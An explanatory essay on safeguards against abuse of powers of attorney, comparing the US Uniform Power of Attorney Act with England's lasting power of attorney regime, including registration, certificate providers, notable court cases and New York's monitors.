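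The right to petition is broad because it is meant to help isolated people. For example, a neighbour or home help could petition if a widow's only son is her attorney. When Whitton wrote in 2007, only twelve states addressed who could petition, and Pennsylvania and Vermont limited the right to the principal and public officials. In the drafters' survey, 89% of lawyers wanted a provision allowing interested people to petition.

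A right to petition is much weaker than supervision, because the neighbour must first notice that something is wrong and then be willing to take the widow's son to court. The neighbour would probably have to do so without seeing the bank statements, since far fewer people can demand the attorney's records directly. Feuding relatives could also misuse the right, which is one reason California and Washington allowed principals to exclude named people from petitioning.

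### Powers that need express words

Section 201 lists acts that a power of attorney must expressly authorise, because they can empty an estate or redirect it. General wording is not enough, however broad. The list includes making gifts, changing trusts or beneficiaries, creating or changing rights of survivorship, waiving the principal's rights under a joint and survivor annuity, and refusing property left to the principal. The attorney also needs express permission to delegate the role to someone else, or to use powers the principal holds as a fiduciary, such as a trustee. Keilitz and colleagues note that lawyers call these "hot powers". The model form has a warning above them, and the principal must initial each one separately.

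Suppose a retired teacher has a $200,000 life insurance policy that names her son and daughter as equal beneficiaries. She signs a power of attorney giving her son "all authority to act for me in every matter, as fully as I could act myself". After she develops dementia, he quarrels with his sister and sends the insurer a form making himself the sole beneficiary.

He has no authority to do this. "All authority" gives him the general powers in the Act, including the power to deal with her insurance, but changing a beneficiary is on the section 201 list of powers that must be granted expressly, and the document never mentions it. It makes no difference that the teacher could have made the change herself, or that he says she would have wanted it. The insurer can see the problem by reading the document and should reject the form. If he had instead withdrawn cash to steal it, the bank would have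 found that the document allowed the withdrawal and would have had to guess at his motives.

If the teacher had initialled the line for beneficiary designations, the insurer could no longer stop her son on that ground. By default, the Act also bars an attorney from using a power to benefit himself unless he is the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant. A nephew or friend would therefore need additional permission in the document, but a son would not. The son would still be breaking his duties if he knew his mother wanted her children to share equally. His sister might discover the change only after the funeral and would then have to prove what their mother expected.

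Even without that line initialled, the general insurance powers would still let the son surrender the policy for its cash value. That might be proper if the money paid for his mother's care, but a breach of duty if he did it to spite his sister. Leaving out the hot powers can also cause problems. An honest attorney may need to make gifts to reduce tax, or to bring the principal's assets below the limit for Medicaid, the public programme that pays for much American nursing-home care. If the document doesn't allow gifts, the family may have to ask a court for a guardianship. Whitton suggests that a couple might give each other these powers but withhold them from the children named as substitutes.

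### Easier to use, and safer?

An obvious criticism is that the Act makes powers of attorney easier for everybody to use, including thieves. Hook and Johnson, in *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, see the wish for wider acceptance and use as the driving force behind the move to comprehensive statutes. The drafters of the 2006 Act openly described an exchange in which banks must usually accept a notarised power but need not investigate the attorney, and the safeguards come instead from the express powers, the attorney's duties and liability, and the right to petition.

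They answer this criticism as they did the one about revoked powers, by saying that a document nobody accepts cannot replace guardianship. English and Wolff warned that people might otherwise turn to other devices, such as joint accounts, which many of their respondents thought more open to abuse than durable powers. In *Estate Planning Documents and Probate*, AARP, the American organisation for older people, likewise asks states both to deter and remedy wrongdoing by attorneys and to require third parties to accept the documents.

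The reply is reasonable, but easier acceptance helps an attorney at every transaction, whereas the duties and the right to petition usually matter only after someone suspects a loss. Only the requirement that certain powers be granted expressly reliably blocks a transaction beforehand, and it does not cover cash withdrawals.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many attorneys are dishonest. If the lawyers' figure of 1% was right, easier acceptance would help 99 families for each one it exposed to greater harm, although that one might lose half of what it owned. If misuse was ten times as common among people who signed a shop-bought form, the case for asking banks to run more checks would be much stronger. The drafters did not know how common misuse was, and Keilitz and colleagues reported in 2013 that efforts to measure the problem had still not succeeded.

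### Adoption and recent changes

New Mexico was the only state with the Act's petition rule in force when Whitton wrote in 2007. Keilitz and colleagues listed 13 states that had enacted the Act by 2013. About 30 states and the District of Columbia have now adopted it. Oklahoma was one of the later states to do so, through its *Uniform Power of Attorney Act 2021* (2021). Legislatures often alter the model Act, so a principal who moves to another state still has reason to have the document checked.

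Legislatures continue to amend these laws. The Virginia General Assembly's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act; agent's duty of disclosure* (2026) revises the state's section on attorneys' duties. Other recent changes concern how people sign. The National Notary Association notes that the District's version permits electronic signatures and does not require a notary, but presumes a notarised signature to be genuine. In Utah, a separate law has allowed people to sign and notarise powers of attorney electronically since 6 May 2026, the National Law Review reports.

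## 2007: England requires registration before use

The American model Act involves no public office until somebody goes to court. England and Wales have had a register since durable powers began there in 1986, but for two decades they relied on the attorney to apply. Under a power signed since October 2007, the attorney has no authority until a public agency registers the document.

### The enduring power, 1986 to 2007

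The *Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985* created the enduring power of attorney (EPA), which covered property and money. The principal signed a standard form that explained the power's effect, and the attorney signed a statement that he understood his duty to register it. The attorney could use the power straight away unless the form provided otherwise. Once he had "reason to believe" that the principal was, or was becoming, mentally incapable, he had to notify the principal and certain relatives and apply to the Court of Protection to register the power.

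The relatives had five weeks to object. They could argue that the power was invalid or had already ended, that the principal was not yet losing mental capacity, that somebody had obtained the signature by fraud or undue pressure, or that the attorney was unsuitable. If they proved fraud, pressure or unsuitability, the court had to revoke the power. While the application was pending, an attorney whose principal had become incapable could do little more than prevent losses and pay for the upkeep of the principal and any dependants.

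Relatives got a chance to object only if the attorney applied to register the power. An attorney who was stealing could avoid applying and keep showing the bank a document that had been valid before the principal lost capacity. If the bank did not know about the loss of capacity, the Act protected it as if the principal had revoked the power without telling the bank, so the principal bore the loss.

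Researchers and law reformers soon criticised the arrangement. In *Enduring Powers of Attorney*, a study for the Lord Chancellor's Department, Cretney, Davis and colleagues (1991) saw "no clear indication of what registration is designed to achieve". The Law Commission, whose own report had led to the 1985 Act, tended to agree in its consultation paper *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1993). Many people had told it that registration burdened attorneys who would have behaved well anyway, while dishonest ones could easily ignore it.

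The Commission also found that registration could harm a capable principal. The court did not usually ask for independent medical evidence, yet once it had registered an EPA, even a principal who had never lost capacity, or had recovered it, could not revoke the power unless the court confirmed the revocation. The form also did not make people think hard about what they were granting. Of the EPAs that attorneys sent for registration, 98.4% gave general authority over all the principal's property. Because the document was so simple, the courts set a low test of capacity for signing it, and a principal could validly sign an EPA on the same day that the attorney applied to register it on grounds of incapacity.

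The Commission provisionally proposed abolishing registration and moving the checks to the day of signing. A solicitor and a doctor would each certify that the principal appeared to understand the document, and two people chosen by the principal would have to acknowledge it before the attorney could act. The Commission considered a register that left the principal's own powers untouched, but said it "may be thought a waste of time". Its final report in 1995 again favoured much stricter signing formalities than those for EPAs, according to Solicitors Journal's *LPAs*.

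Parliament kept registration and made it compulsory for everyone. The Ministry of Justice's *Memorandum to the Justice Select Committee* (2010) explains that the government did not know how many EPAs were in use, so it could not judge how much fraud was taking place or how many attorneys were still using powers they should have registered. Registration before use also meets the Commission's main objection, because a dishonest attorney gains nothing by failing to register if the unregistered document gives him no authority and the bank knows to refuse it.

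### The lasting power of attorney

The lasting power of attorney (LPA) replaced the EPA on 1 October 2007. Sections 9 to 14 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* provide for two types. One covers property and financial affairs, and the attorney can use it while the principal has capacity, unless the document forbids this. The other covers health and welfare, and the attorney can use it only when the principal lacks capacity for the decision, or the attorney reasonably believes so. A person who wants both usually fills in two forms and pays two fees.

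Attorneys of either type must act in the principal's best interests and follow the Act's general principles, which include helping principals make their own decisions where possible. A person who is bankrupt or subject to a debt relief order cannot be appointed as an attorney for financial affairs. This is one of the few conditions that concern the attorney's own finances, and it does not exclude people in financial difficulty who have not reached either of those stages.

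Section 12 narrowly limits the gifts an attorney may make. The attorney may give presents on customary occasions, such as birthdays, weddings and religious festivals, to people (including the attorney) who are related to or connected with the principal. The attorney may also give to charities that the principal supported or might have supported. The value of each gift must be reasonable in the circumstances, especially given the size of the principal's estate.

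Suppose a man with £300,000 has made his daughter his attorney. She can spend £50 of his money on a birthday present for her nephew. If she gives herself £15,000 at Christmas, the amount is almost certainly too large, even though Christmas is a customary occasion for gifts. If she gives her brother £15,000 in March to reduce inheritance tax, the gift falls outside section 12 however wealthy their father is, because there is no customary occasion. She would need approval from the Court of Protection, which can authorise larger gifts under section 23 of the Act.

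An American principal can allow larger gifts by initialling a line on the model form, whereas an English principal can tighten the limit in section 12 but cannot loosen it. The English rule protects a principal whose son talks him into signing away too much, but it also means that families who agree about a sensible gift above the limit must apply to court. The limit is also hard to enforce at the time of a transfer, because a bank cannot tell whether £15,000 is a gift, a repayment or payment for a new boiler.

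The Court of Protection can also order an attorney under an LPA to produce accounts and records if the principal lacks the capacity to demand them. It can stop the registration of an LPA if somebody obtained it by fraud or undue pressure, or if the intended attorney proposes to act against the principal's best interests. The court can therefore prevent a loss before the attorney has used the power, but only if someone brings it the evidence.

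### One application, from signing to use

Suppose a retired bus driver appoints his daughter and son to manage his money and lets either of them act alone. *The Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations* (2007) set the order of signing. He first reads the official information and signs in front of a witness. An independent certificate provider then certifies that he understands the document and that nobody is defrauding or pressuring him. The daughter and son sign last, each confirming that they have read the information and understand their duties.

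Under Schedule 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the father or either child can apply to the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) to register the power. The applicant must first notify anyone the father has named for this purpose, in this case his sister. The OPG then notifies whichever of the father and children did not apply, so if the daughter applies alone, it writes to her father and brother. Anyone who knowingly makes an important false statement in the application risks up to two years in prison.

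A waiting period follows so that the people notified can object. It was six weeks in 2010, when the Ministry of Justice complained that applicants sometimes mistook it for administrative delay. They can object to the Office of the Public Guardian if an event has ended the power, such as the bankruptcy of a sole attorney, but must go to the Court of Protection if they suspect fraud or pressure.

The father's own objection carries more weight. If his daughter applied and he objects, the OPG cannot register the LPA unless the court finds that he lacks the capacity to object. Schedule 1 does not require him to prove anything against her. This is a strong protection for a man who signed under pressure and has since changed his mind, if he receives the OPG's letter and can act on it. If his daughter lives with him and opens his post, he may never see the letter.

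If nobody objects and the form is in order, the OPG must register the LPA. It notifies the father and both children. The daughter can take the registered document to his bank the same day, even if he is healthy and expects to manage his own money for years.

The main differences between the two kinds of power are as follows.

| | Enduring power (EPA) | Lasting power (LPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Property and money | Property and money, or health and welfare |
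| First use | On signing, unless the document says otherwise | After registration |
| Time of registration | When the attorney believes the principal is losing or has lost capacity | Before any use |
| Independent certificate at signing | No | Yes |
| People told about the application | The principal and relatives on a statutory list | Anyone the principal has named, and whichever of the principal and attorneys did not apply |
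| Objection to the attorney personally | General unsuitability | Misconduct, actual or proposed |
| Revocation after registration | Needs the court's confirmation | A principal with capacity can revoke alone |
| Gifts | Modest seasonal and family gifts, and gifts to the principal's usual charities | Modest gifts on customary occasions, and gifts to the principal's usual charities |
| New powers today | No, but those signed before October 2007 remain valid | Yes |

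The Law Society's *LPA practice note* (2022) confirms that an EPA signed before October 2007 is still valid without registration, and that the attorney only has to register it when they believe the principal is losing capacity. Mondaq's *Delivering a verdict on lasting powers of attorney* describes a rush to sign EPAs in the autumn of 2007, while people still could, and expresses regret at the loss of a quick way to appoint someone when, for example, a relative has to go into hospital. Someone who signed at 65 during that rush would be about 84 now, an age at which the weakness in the 1985 Act matters most. Nobody knows how many unregistered EPAs are still in use.

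### What the OPG checks

Before an LPA is registered, the OPG checks the document and certain people have a chance to object. The OPG checks that the LPA is on the right form, contains the required statements and certificate, and was signed in the right order. It can overlook trivial departures from the form. If it finds an instruction that could not legally work, it must ask the Court of Protection, which can strike out that instruction and let the rest stand. Unless the court directs otherwise, the OPG must also refuse to register an LPA that would conflict with the powers of a deputy, someone the court has appointed to manage the affairs of a person without capacity.

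Under Schedule 1, the OPG must register the power if the paperwork is correct and nobody objects. It is not required to judge whether the attorney is honest, and an official could not refuse registration on a hunch that he was not. The only independent opinion about fraud or pressure is the certificate, which the OPG receives as a signed statement.

Registration also comes too early to show anything about the attorney's later conduct. Butler Cole (2017) points out that an attorney, unlike a deputy, does not file annual accounts and is not routinely supervised by the OPG or the court. People who rely on the power may still read too much into the OPG's approval. Solicitors Journal's *Difficult decisions* describes a solicitor instructed by an attorney to sell the principal's home. The solicitor can see that the attorney has authority, but not whether the sale is necessary, whether the principal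 could make the decision, or whether the principal is just away on holiday.

The 2005 Act also ended a warning to relatives. When an honest attorney registered an EPA, the relatives learned that the principal was losing capacity and could ask whether the attorney was still suitable. An LPA may be registered ten years before the principal shows any sign of dementia, and the attorney does not have to notify anyone when the dementia begins. Dishonest attorneys had ignored the old duty to notify, so ending it probably helped few thieves. But some attorneys start out honest and get into debt later, and a notice at the onset of incapacity would prompt the family to start watching at the right time.

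The Ministry of Justice reported in 2010 that objections to EPAs outnumbered objections to LPAs by six to one, and suggested that this might show the new system was working. The difference may also have other causes. Attorneys registered EPAs when the principal was losing capacity, which is when families tend to quarrel about money, whereas many of the first LPAs came from people who were well. The EPA rules also required notice to relatives whether or not the principal wanted them to know, and when fewer people hear about a power, fewer will object to it, even when there is good reason to.

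The register reliably shows which LPAs exist. A bank can refuse an unregistered one, and a niece can find out who holds authority over her aunt's money. The Law Society describes searches as free and easy, and says the OPG aims to answer urgent requests from the NHS and local authorities within 24 hours during the working week. Under the 1985 Act, a search would not have shown an EPA that the attorney had chosen not to register.

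### Volume, delay and rejected forms

In the three years after October 2007, the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) received 265,000 LPAs and EPAs for registration. It now receives that number about every two months. *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives a total of 1,589,500 applications for the year to March 2026, or 6,307 a day, with 11,645 on the busiest day. The register held 10,620,245 powers at the end of the year. That figure overstates the number of people protected, since many principals have both types of LPA. It may also include powers whose principals have died without anyone telling the OPG.

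Registration took an average of 45 working days in 2025 to 2026, down from 49 the year before but still above the target of 40. Which?'s *Nearly 30,000 Lasting Power of Attorney applications rejected* reports that an earlier freedom of information request by the wealth manager Quilter found an average of 91.5 working days, about twice as long. The attorney has no authority under the LPA during the current wait of about nine weeks, whereas the 1985 Act let an attorney pay for the principal's care while the court considered the application.

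These volumes help to explain why the OPG checks forms rather than people. Spending one extra hour looking into each attorney would add about 1.6 million hours a year, the work of roughly 1,000 full-time staff. Applicants would have to pay for it, because the OPG aims to cover its costs from fees. The fee for each LPA rose from £82 to £92 in November 2025, according to *Why professional help matters* by the law firm Anthony Gold.

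The OPG rejects tens of thousands of applications a year. MoneyWeek's *50,000 power of attorney applications rejected* reports 50,918 rejections in 2023/24, or 3.7% of the total. Professional Paraplanner's *Tens of thousands of lasting power of attorneys rejected every year* (2026) reports 48,945 in 2024/25 and, on provisional figures, 39,781 in 2025/26, or about 2.5%. All three figures come from freedom of information requests. The law firm WSP Solicitors (2025), also using a freedom of information request, counted 133,760 rejections in 2024, about 9% of applications. The difference may be one of definition. The OPG calls a form "imperfect" if the applicant can correct it by replacing a page or two, and invalid if the principal must start again. A count that included both would be much higher.

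On either count, the rejections are poor evidence that the OPG is stopping abuse. The reasons advisers give are clerical: signatures in the wrong order, pages out of sequence, or information in the wrong box. MoneyWeek's *Lasting power of attorney rejections soar 200% costing families £5 million* adds names and dates that a reviewer found hard to read, and quotes a complaint that reviewers are inconsistent. A mistake in the signing order could occasionally be a sign of something worse, for instance if a son collected the signatures himself and had the certificate filled in afterwards. But a son planning a theft has good reason to fill in the form carefully, and if the OPG returns it, he can correct the error and apply again.

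A rejection can do more harm to an honest family. If the form is invalid and the father has developed dementia since signing it, he may no longer have the capacity to sign another. His children would then have to ask the Court of Protection to appoint a deputy, which in 2017 cost £400 in application fees and usually £320 a year for supervision, according to Butler Cole. The research by Cretney and colleagues found the same problem with EPAs in 1991. Technical defects made many of them impossible to register, and the court had to appoint a receiver, as deputies were then called.

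## Since 2007: the certificate provider's check at signing

When the OPG registers an LPA, it relies on one outsider, the certificate provider, to have checked that the principal understood the document and signed it freely. The Law Commission had wanted a solicitor and a doctor to do this, but the rules that took effect in 2007 let a neighbour do it.

### Three opinions, and who may give them

Under Schedule 1 of the 2005 Act, the certifier states that, in their opinion, when the principal signs, the principal understands the purpose of the LPA and the scope of the authority it confers, nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to induce the principal to make it, and nothing else would prevent the document from creating an LPA.

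A certifier can test understanding fairly well through conversation. It might reveal, for example, that a mother knows her son will "look after the bank" but doesn't realise that he could also sell her house, or that he could start using the power next month. Fraud and pressure are harder to judge because the people responsible will try to hide them. The last opinion is a catch-all that would cover an attorney whom the certifier knows to be bankrupt.

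According to Brabners' *Lasting Powers of Attorney*, a law firm's warning to certifiers, the certifier must be over 18, must have read the LPA, and must either have known the principal for at least two years or have relevant skills and expertise. The 2007 regulations list doctors and other registered health professionals, lawyers, registered social workers and independent mental capacity advocates as examples of skilled people. Others may act if they reasonably consider that their professional skills make them competent to do so.

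The regulations bar people who are likely to have an interest in the outcome from certifying. These include the principal's relatives, the attorney, the attorney's relatives, anyone the principal has appointed under another LPA or EPA, and business partners and employees of the principal or the attorney. If the principal lives in a care home, its owners, managers and staff may not certify, and neither may their relatives. But a certifier needs no training or licence, and the list of barred people does not include people with criminal convictions.

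There is a case for accepting friends as certificate providers, because someone who has known a widow for twenty years may realise that she has always distrusted the nephew she is now appointing. A solicitor meeting her for the first time would miss this. But a friend may find it rude to question her closely, and may not know what to ask.

### A competent interview

The OPG wants the certifier to talk to the principal without the attorneys or anyone else present, according to a will-writing firm's guide, *Who can be an LPA Certificate Provider?*. Burges Salmon's *LPAs and the duties of a certificate provider* suggests that the certifier use this conversation to ask the principal to explain any instructions in the LPA, and to find out who prepared it and whether anybody else has been directing or helping. It also suggests asking whether the principal has concerns about the document or how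 it came to be written.

The retired bus driver is appointing his daughter and son. His daughter might fill in the form and drive him to a neighbour's house to have it certified. If the neighbour asks whether he is happy with it, he will probably say yes, whether or not he knows what it is. The neighbour would learn more by asking him to explain what his children will be able to do. If he says they can collect his pension, she can ask whether they could also sell his house, when they could start, and how he would stop them. She should also ask why he chose these two and what would happen if they disagreed, since either can act alone. His daughter's help with the form is normal in most families, but it is a reason to ask what she told him about it.

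Burges Salmon advises the certifier to write down the principal's answers and the conclusions drawn from them. Questions about an LPA may not arise for ten years, by which time the principal may not remember the meeting and the certifier may remember little of it.

### An old friend in the New Forest

The LPA in *Re AH* (2016) easily met the acquaintance rule. suesspiciousminds' *The Costa dignity…. Financial abuse case*, a legal blog post, quotes much of the judgment. Alma was about 90 when she appointed her niece's husband, Colin, in 2011. The certifier owned a hotel in the New Forest and described her as a friend of 25 years who always "popped in to see me" when she visited the area.

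By the time of the judgment, Alma was 95 and living in a nursing home in Oldham. Her dementia was so advanced that she could not speak. Colin had run up a debt of about £100,000 in nursing fees and could not explain how he had spent £29,489 of her money. He had given her £290 in two and a half years, and most of her clothes were hand-me-downs from former residents. Somebody had also paid a cinema, a carvery and a coffee shop from the joint account he held with her.

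Alma could no longer revoke the LPA herself, so the judge revoked it, for reasons that all concerned Colin's conduct. The court did not have to decide whether the certificate had been right. The blogger doubts that Alma had capacity in 2011, but even if she had understood the document perfectly and nobody had pressured her, she would have suffered the same losses. A friend who saw her on holidays could reasonably judge whether she seemed herself, but he had little basis for judging Colin, and the certificate did not require him to.

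### Whether the certifier must form an opinion

The certificate itself was at issue in *TA v The Public Guardian* (2023). In June 2019, an elderly woman known as KA made an LPA appointing her three children to manage her property and money. According to Dunkley's *Importance Of The Duties Of The Certificate Provider When Executing A Lasting Power Of Attorney*, she revoked it in July 2020. In early 2021 she signed two new LPAs, one for money and one for health, which named only her daughter, TA.

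One of KA's sons instructed solicitors so that she could replace the LPAs. The solicitor who visited her concluded that she no longer had the capacity to make an LPA, and the OPG began to investigate. Huggins Law's *Ruling That LPAs Not Valid Upheld* reports that KA told a Court of Protection Visitor she wanted all three children to make decisions together, but could not explain why she had appointed only one.

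The certifier was TA's former mother-in-law and a close friend of KA. According to her account in the law report *TA v The Public Guardian [2024] WTLR 1125* (2024), she asked KA whether she was happy with the LPAs, and KA expressed no wishes about who her attorneys should be or how they should act.

Parklane Plowden's *TA v the Public Guardian and duties of a Certificate Provider* (2024) explains that Judge McCabe found both LPAs invalid and TA appealed to Mrs Justice Lieven. The appeal depended on whether a completed certificate was enough in itself, and Lieven J held that it was not, because the certifier must actually have formed the opinions in it. That must be right, since if a signature were enough, the check would not protect a donor whose certifier had signed as a favour.

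Today's Wills and Probate's *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update* calls the decision a clarification of what was probably already common practice. That may be true of solicitors, but a family friend who has never heard of the case could easily make the same mistake. Under the ruling, a certifier who asks good questions but honestly reaches the wrong answer has still formed an opinion, though the LPA will fail anyway if the principal lacked capacity.

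The decision removed a document that KA may not have understood. But if the visiting solicitor was right, KA could not sign another, and she had already revoked the 2019 power, which reflected what she now said she wanted. Unless a court found that she had lacked the capacity to revoke that power, somebody would have to apply to become her deputy.

### The will writer with a fraud conviction

In 2026 the Court of Protection had to decide whether a dishonest past could disqualify a certifier. Senior Judge Hilder cancelled six LPAs in test cases ([2026] EWCOP 47), and another 24 cases are waiting to be considered in light of that decision. Rose (2026) gives the background in *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"*. In 2013 Robert Clive Pannell was jailed for five years for defrauding a company and its creditors, and banned from being a company director for seven years.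 He later undertook not to be a director until 2029. He changed his name to Robert Cornford in 2016, broke the ban and the undertaking, and after his release set up as a self-employed will writer.

The test cases concerned three principals who signed their LPAs in late 2020 or early 2021. They had chosen Cornford as a professional certifier, not as a friend, and one of them had met him at a market stall. He was then a member of the Society of Will Writers, whose stated purpose includes vetting practitioners through "stringent entry and ongoing requirements".

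The Society's managing director told the OPG that it would not admit anyone who had committed fraud, but it did not require applicants to disclose previous names or spent convictions, which are those old enough that the law lets people treat them as over for most purposes. Cornford was a member from June 2020 to January 2023, and his conviction was unspent throughout, as it did not become spent until November 2025. He said that nobody had asked about convictions when he joined, and that he kept his membership after telling the managing director about his own. He left rather than comply with recommendations the Society made after investigating a consumer's complaint.

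None of this came to light through registration. A county court judge grew concerned about Cornford and told Hilder, who ordered the OPG to investigate.

Cornford argued that he had been punished and the law should let him rebuild his life. Hilder found him "evasive" about the conviction and held that the conviction was incompatible with being a certificate provider. Under the regulations, a professional certifier must reasonably believe they are competent to judge, among other things, whether somebody is defrauding the principal. Cornford's argument about rehabilitation deserves some weight, and would deserve more if he had certified these documents after the conviction was spent. But a man with an unspent conviction for fraud was a poor choice to certify that nobody was defrauding the principal.

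Hilder warned the Society to close the gap in its procedures if it wished "to be taken seriously". Whether the ruling applies to people who do not certify as professionals is less clear. Someone with the same record who had known the principal for two years would not be on the regulations' list of barred people, and the OPG does not check certifiers' criminal records when it registers an LPA.

The principals lost their LPAs although they had done nothing wrong, and the judge did not need proof that any attorney had stolen from them. Those who have capacity can make new LPAs, but anyone who has lost capacity since 2021 will need a deputy. The certifier is best placed to prevent the mistake but has the least to lose from it, because the 2005 Act has no comparable penalty for a certifier who is merely careless.

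### What one conversation can miss

Thousands of people a day apply to register an LPA, so a handful of bad certificates cannot show how well the check usually works. Its successes mostly go unrecorded. If a neighbour refuses to sign the certificate because a frightened man keeps glancing at the door, the family may abandon the LPA, and the OPG never receives a form. A son may also decide against forcing an LPA on his mother because he knows a stranger will question her alone. Both effects are plausible, but they cannot be measured from the court cases.

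A private meeting protects least against pressure that continues after it ends. If the bus driver depends on his daughter for meals and goes home with her afterwards, he may give the answers she expects even when she is out of the room. An experienced interviewer might notice that the answers sound rehearsed, and a friend might notice that they don't sound like him, but neither can be sure. The law does not require the certificate provider to speak to the daughter or look into her debts.

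Like registration, the certificate comes too early to show how the attorney will behave. The certifier has no further role, and nobody has to tell them how the attorney used the power.

The certifier need not be present when the principal signs, even though the certificate concerns the principal's understanding at that time. According to Today's Wills and Probate's *Lasting powers of attorney overhaul*, certifiers in the planned online system will have to witness the principal's signature and take steps to ensure that the principal understands the document. They are also expected to go through identity checks, which would confirm who they are but not test their judgment.

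### Should only professionals certify?

Denzil Lush, who had recently retired as Senior Judge of the Court of Protection, criticised the lack of safeguards in powers of attorney on BBC radio in 2017 and said he would not sign one himself. Kingsley Napley's *Powers of attorney too risky* reports that he thought a professional deputy would be safer. A more modest proposal is to keep LPAs but restrict who may certify them. The planned system will not do this, and some commentators want the government to reconsider once it is running. The Estate Registry, which sells end-of-life services, made the comparison with conveyancing and probate in the sponsored article on the overhaul, describing both as regulated.

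Scotland and Singapore already require certifiers to belong to certain professions. A Scottish certifier must be a practising solicitor, an advocate or a registered doctor, and must interview the principal immediately before the signing. Singapore accepts practising lawyers, psychiatrists, and doctors whom its Public Guardian has accredited.

Professionals have more to lose than a careless neighbour, who has no licence at risk. Legal Futures' *Ban for Co-op estate planner over LPA dishonesty* describes Ian Heslop, a consultant at Co-operative Legal Services who falsely confirmed that he had witnessed signatures on an LPA. His employer dismissed him, and he can no longer work for a regulated law firm without permission from the Solicitors Regulation Authority. But regulation did not prevent the false statement, even though Heslop was working under a solicitor's supervision when he made it.

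Certification by a skilled professional also failed in the case of RD, the man with a learning disability whose 2009 LPA a court later found invalid. His certifier was a legal executive, a qualified lawyer who is not a solicitor. Landmark Chambers' *Approach to assessing Lasting Power of Attorney capacity clarified* recounts that RD's mother had consulted the legal executive, who advised that RD should have an LPA. RD signed one some days later, appointing his mother and brothers.

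RD's disability was lifelong, so his capacity in 2009 was unlikely to have differed much from when the case came to court. Elliot, who represented the Public Guardian, draws two lessons for certifiers in *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified*. They should record how they adapted their assessment to the person's impairment, and take account of the influence of well-meaning relatives. The second lesson applies especially to paid advisers, since a relative may have brought them the work.

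Professional certificates also cost money. yourLPA's *LPA pricing gap* found that solicitors' published charges for couples ranged from £900 to £2,400. yourLPA sells a competing service and has an interest in making solicitors look expensive, and a certificate alone should cost much less than having a solicitor prepare everything. If a certificate cost £150, the total for 1,000 principals would be £150,000. If attorneys later stole from ten of those principals, roughly the 1% that American lawyers estimated in the 1990s, and took £100,000 each time, professional certificates would have to prevent two of the ten thefts to pay for themselves.

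That might be achievable if most dishonest attorneys pressured or tricked the principal into signing. If most began honestly, a better interview at the start would stop very few of them. A compulsory fee would also lead some people to put off making an LPA until it was too late.

The evidence supports asking more of friends who act as certifiers, but not banning them. The form could require the certifier to write down, in the principal's own words, what the attorney will be able to do and why the principal chose that person. In KA's case, the certifier would have had nothing to write about her choice of attorney. Paid certifiers could also be required to declare their convictions and former names, which would have added very little to the cost of an LPA and might have exposed Cornford before he certified one.

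## Since 2007: notified people, named monitors and co-attorneys

A certificate provider usually meets the principal once, before the attorney has done anything, so a principal who wants somebody to watch the attorney needs another person. In England, the principal can have a relative notified of the application to register the LPA. In New York, the principal can appoint a monitor with a right to see the records. A principal in either place can also appoint two attorneys in the hope that each will check the other's conduct. In Japan and Germany, a court can appoint a supervisor. These people differ in when they check on the attorney, what they can see and whether they can stop a payment.

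### Notified people in England

Under Schedule 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a principal must either name people to be notified of an application to register the LPA or state that there is nobody to notify. The *Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations* allow up to five names. An attorney cannot be one of them.

When the retired bus driver's daughter applies to register his LPA, she must write to his sister herself. A dishonest daughter could decide not to send the letter, but she would risk prosecution if she then declared on the application that she had.

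The sister has three weeks from the date of the notice to object. The OPG must wait four weeks after sending its own notices. The wait was six weeks before the change described in the Ministry of Justice's *Transforming the Services of the Office of the Public Guardian* (2013). Delays in registration do not extend her deadline. If she is abroad for a month, she may come home too late to object, though she can still report a concern to the OPG.

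If she applies to the Court of Protection in time and tells the OPG, the OPG cannot register the LPA until the court directs it to. She can therefore stop registration before proving anything, but only by starting a court case against her niece.

Being notified gives her no right to see his bank statements, and nobody has to tell her when her niece first uses the power.

### From near-compulsory to optional

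Principals used to have to name at least one "person to be told" or find a second certificate provider (Office of the Public Guardian, 2013). The Ministry of Justice reported that some named people they barely knew, just to avoid finding a second certificate provider. People who barely know the principal are unlikely to notice that anything is wrong.

New forms removed the requirement for a second certificate on 1 July 2015. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Lasting power of attorney forms are changing from Wednesday 1 July* (2015) explains that the requirement had made it difficult for some people to make an LPA. By 2017, 83% of LPAs named nobody to notify, according to internal OPG research cited in the Ministry of Justice's *Modernising Lasting Powers of Attorney* (2021). The ministry gives no figure for the years before 2015, so the effect of the change is unclear.

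An overwhelming majority of the solicitors surveyed saw little value in notification and did not recommend it. Some did see a use for it when a principal signs an LPA but delays registering it. That is a good reason to name someone. If the LPA is left unregistered for ten years, the notice will go out when somebody wants to use it, which is a much better time for relatives to ask questions than when it was signed.

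Objections are rare. In 2019/20, the OPG carried out 227 investigations after third parties objected, roughly one for every 4,000 applications. Most concerned the principal's capacity to make the LPA, and the OPG referred 115 of them to the Court of Protection. These objectors had no right to notice, and were typically local authorities or relatives whom nobody had told. In the calendar year 2020, the court received 47 applications about objections.

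The ministry does not report how many objections came from notified people or how many the court upheld, so these figures cannot show whether notice prevents abuse. They suggest that people the principal did not choose to notify can also have serious concerns. The ministry's preferred reform would let anyone object, and would send every objection to the OPG first. Parliament has since passed the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, but its changes to registration have not yet come into force.

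### Monitors who can demand records

New York allows a principal to appoint a monitor who can check the attorney's financial transactions. Under section 5-1509 of the state's General Obligations Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Appointment of monitor* (2014), the monitor can require the attorney to provide a record of all receipts, payments and transactions, and can request records held by third parties, including banks.

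Access to the bank's records is especially useful to a monitor, because a dishonest attorney can write convincing false accounts. If the attorney's record shows $900 for a plumber and the bank's shows $900 going to the attorney's own account, the monitor can ask for the plumber's invoice.

The law firm Cole Schotz explains that the monitor can bring a special proceeding to compel an attorney who refuses to produce the records. *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-1510*, published by Public.Law, allows the same kind of proceeding to determine whether the power is valid. If the court suspends the power or removes the attorney, it can order the attorney to hand over the principal's property, according to the text published by FindLaw. The monitor cannot block a withdrawal without the court's help, and would usually discover a theft only after the money was gone.

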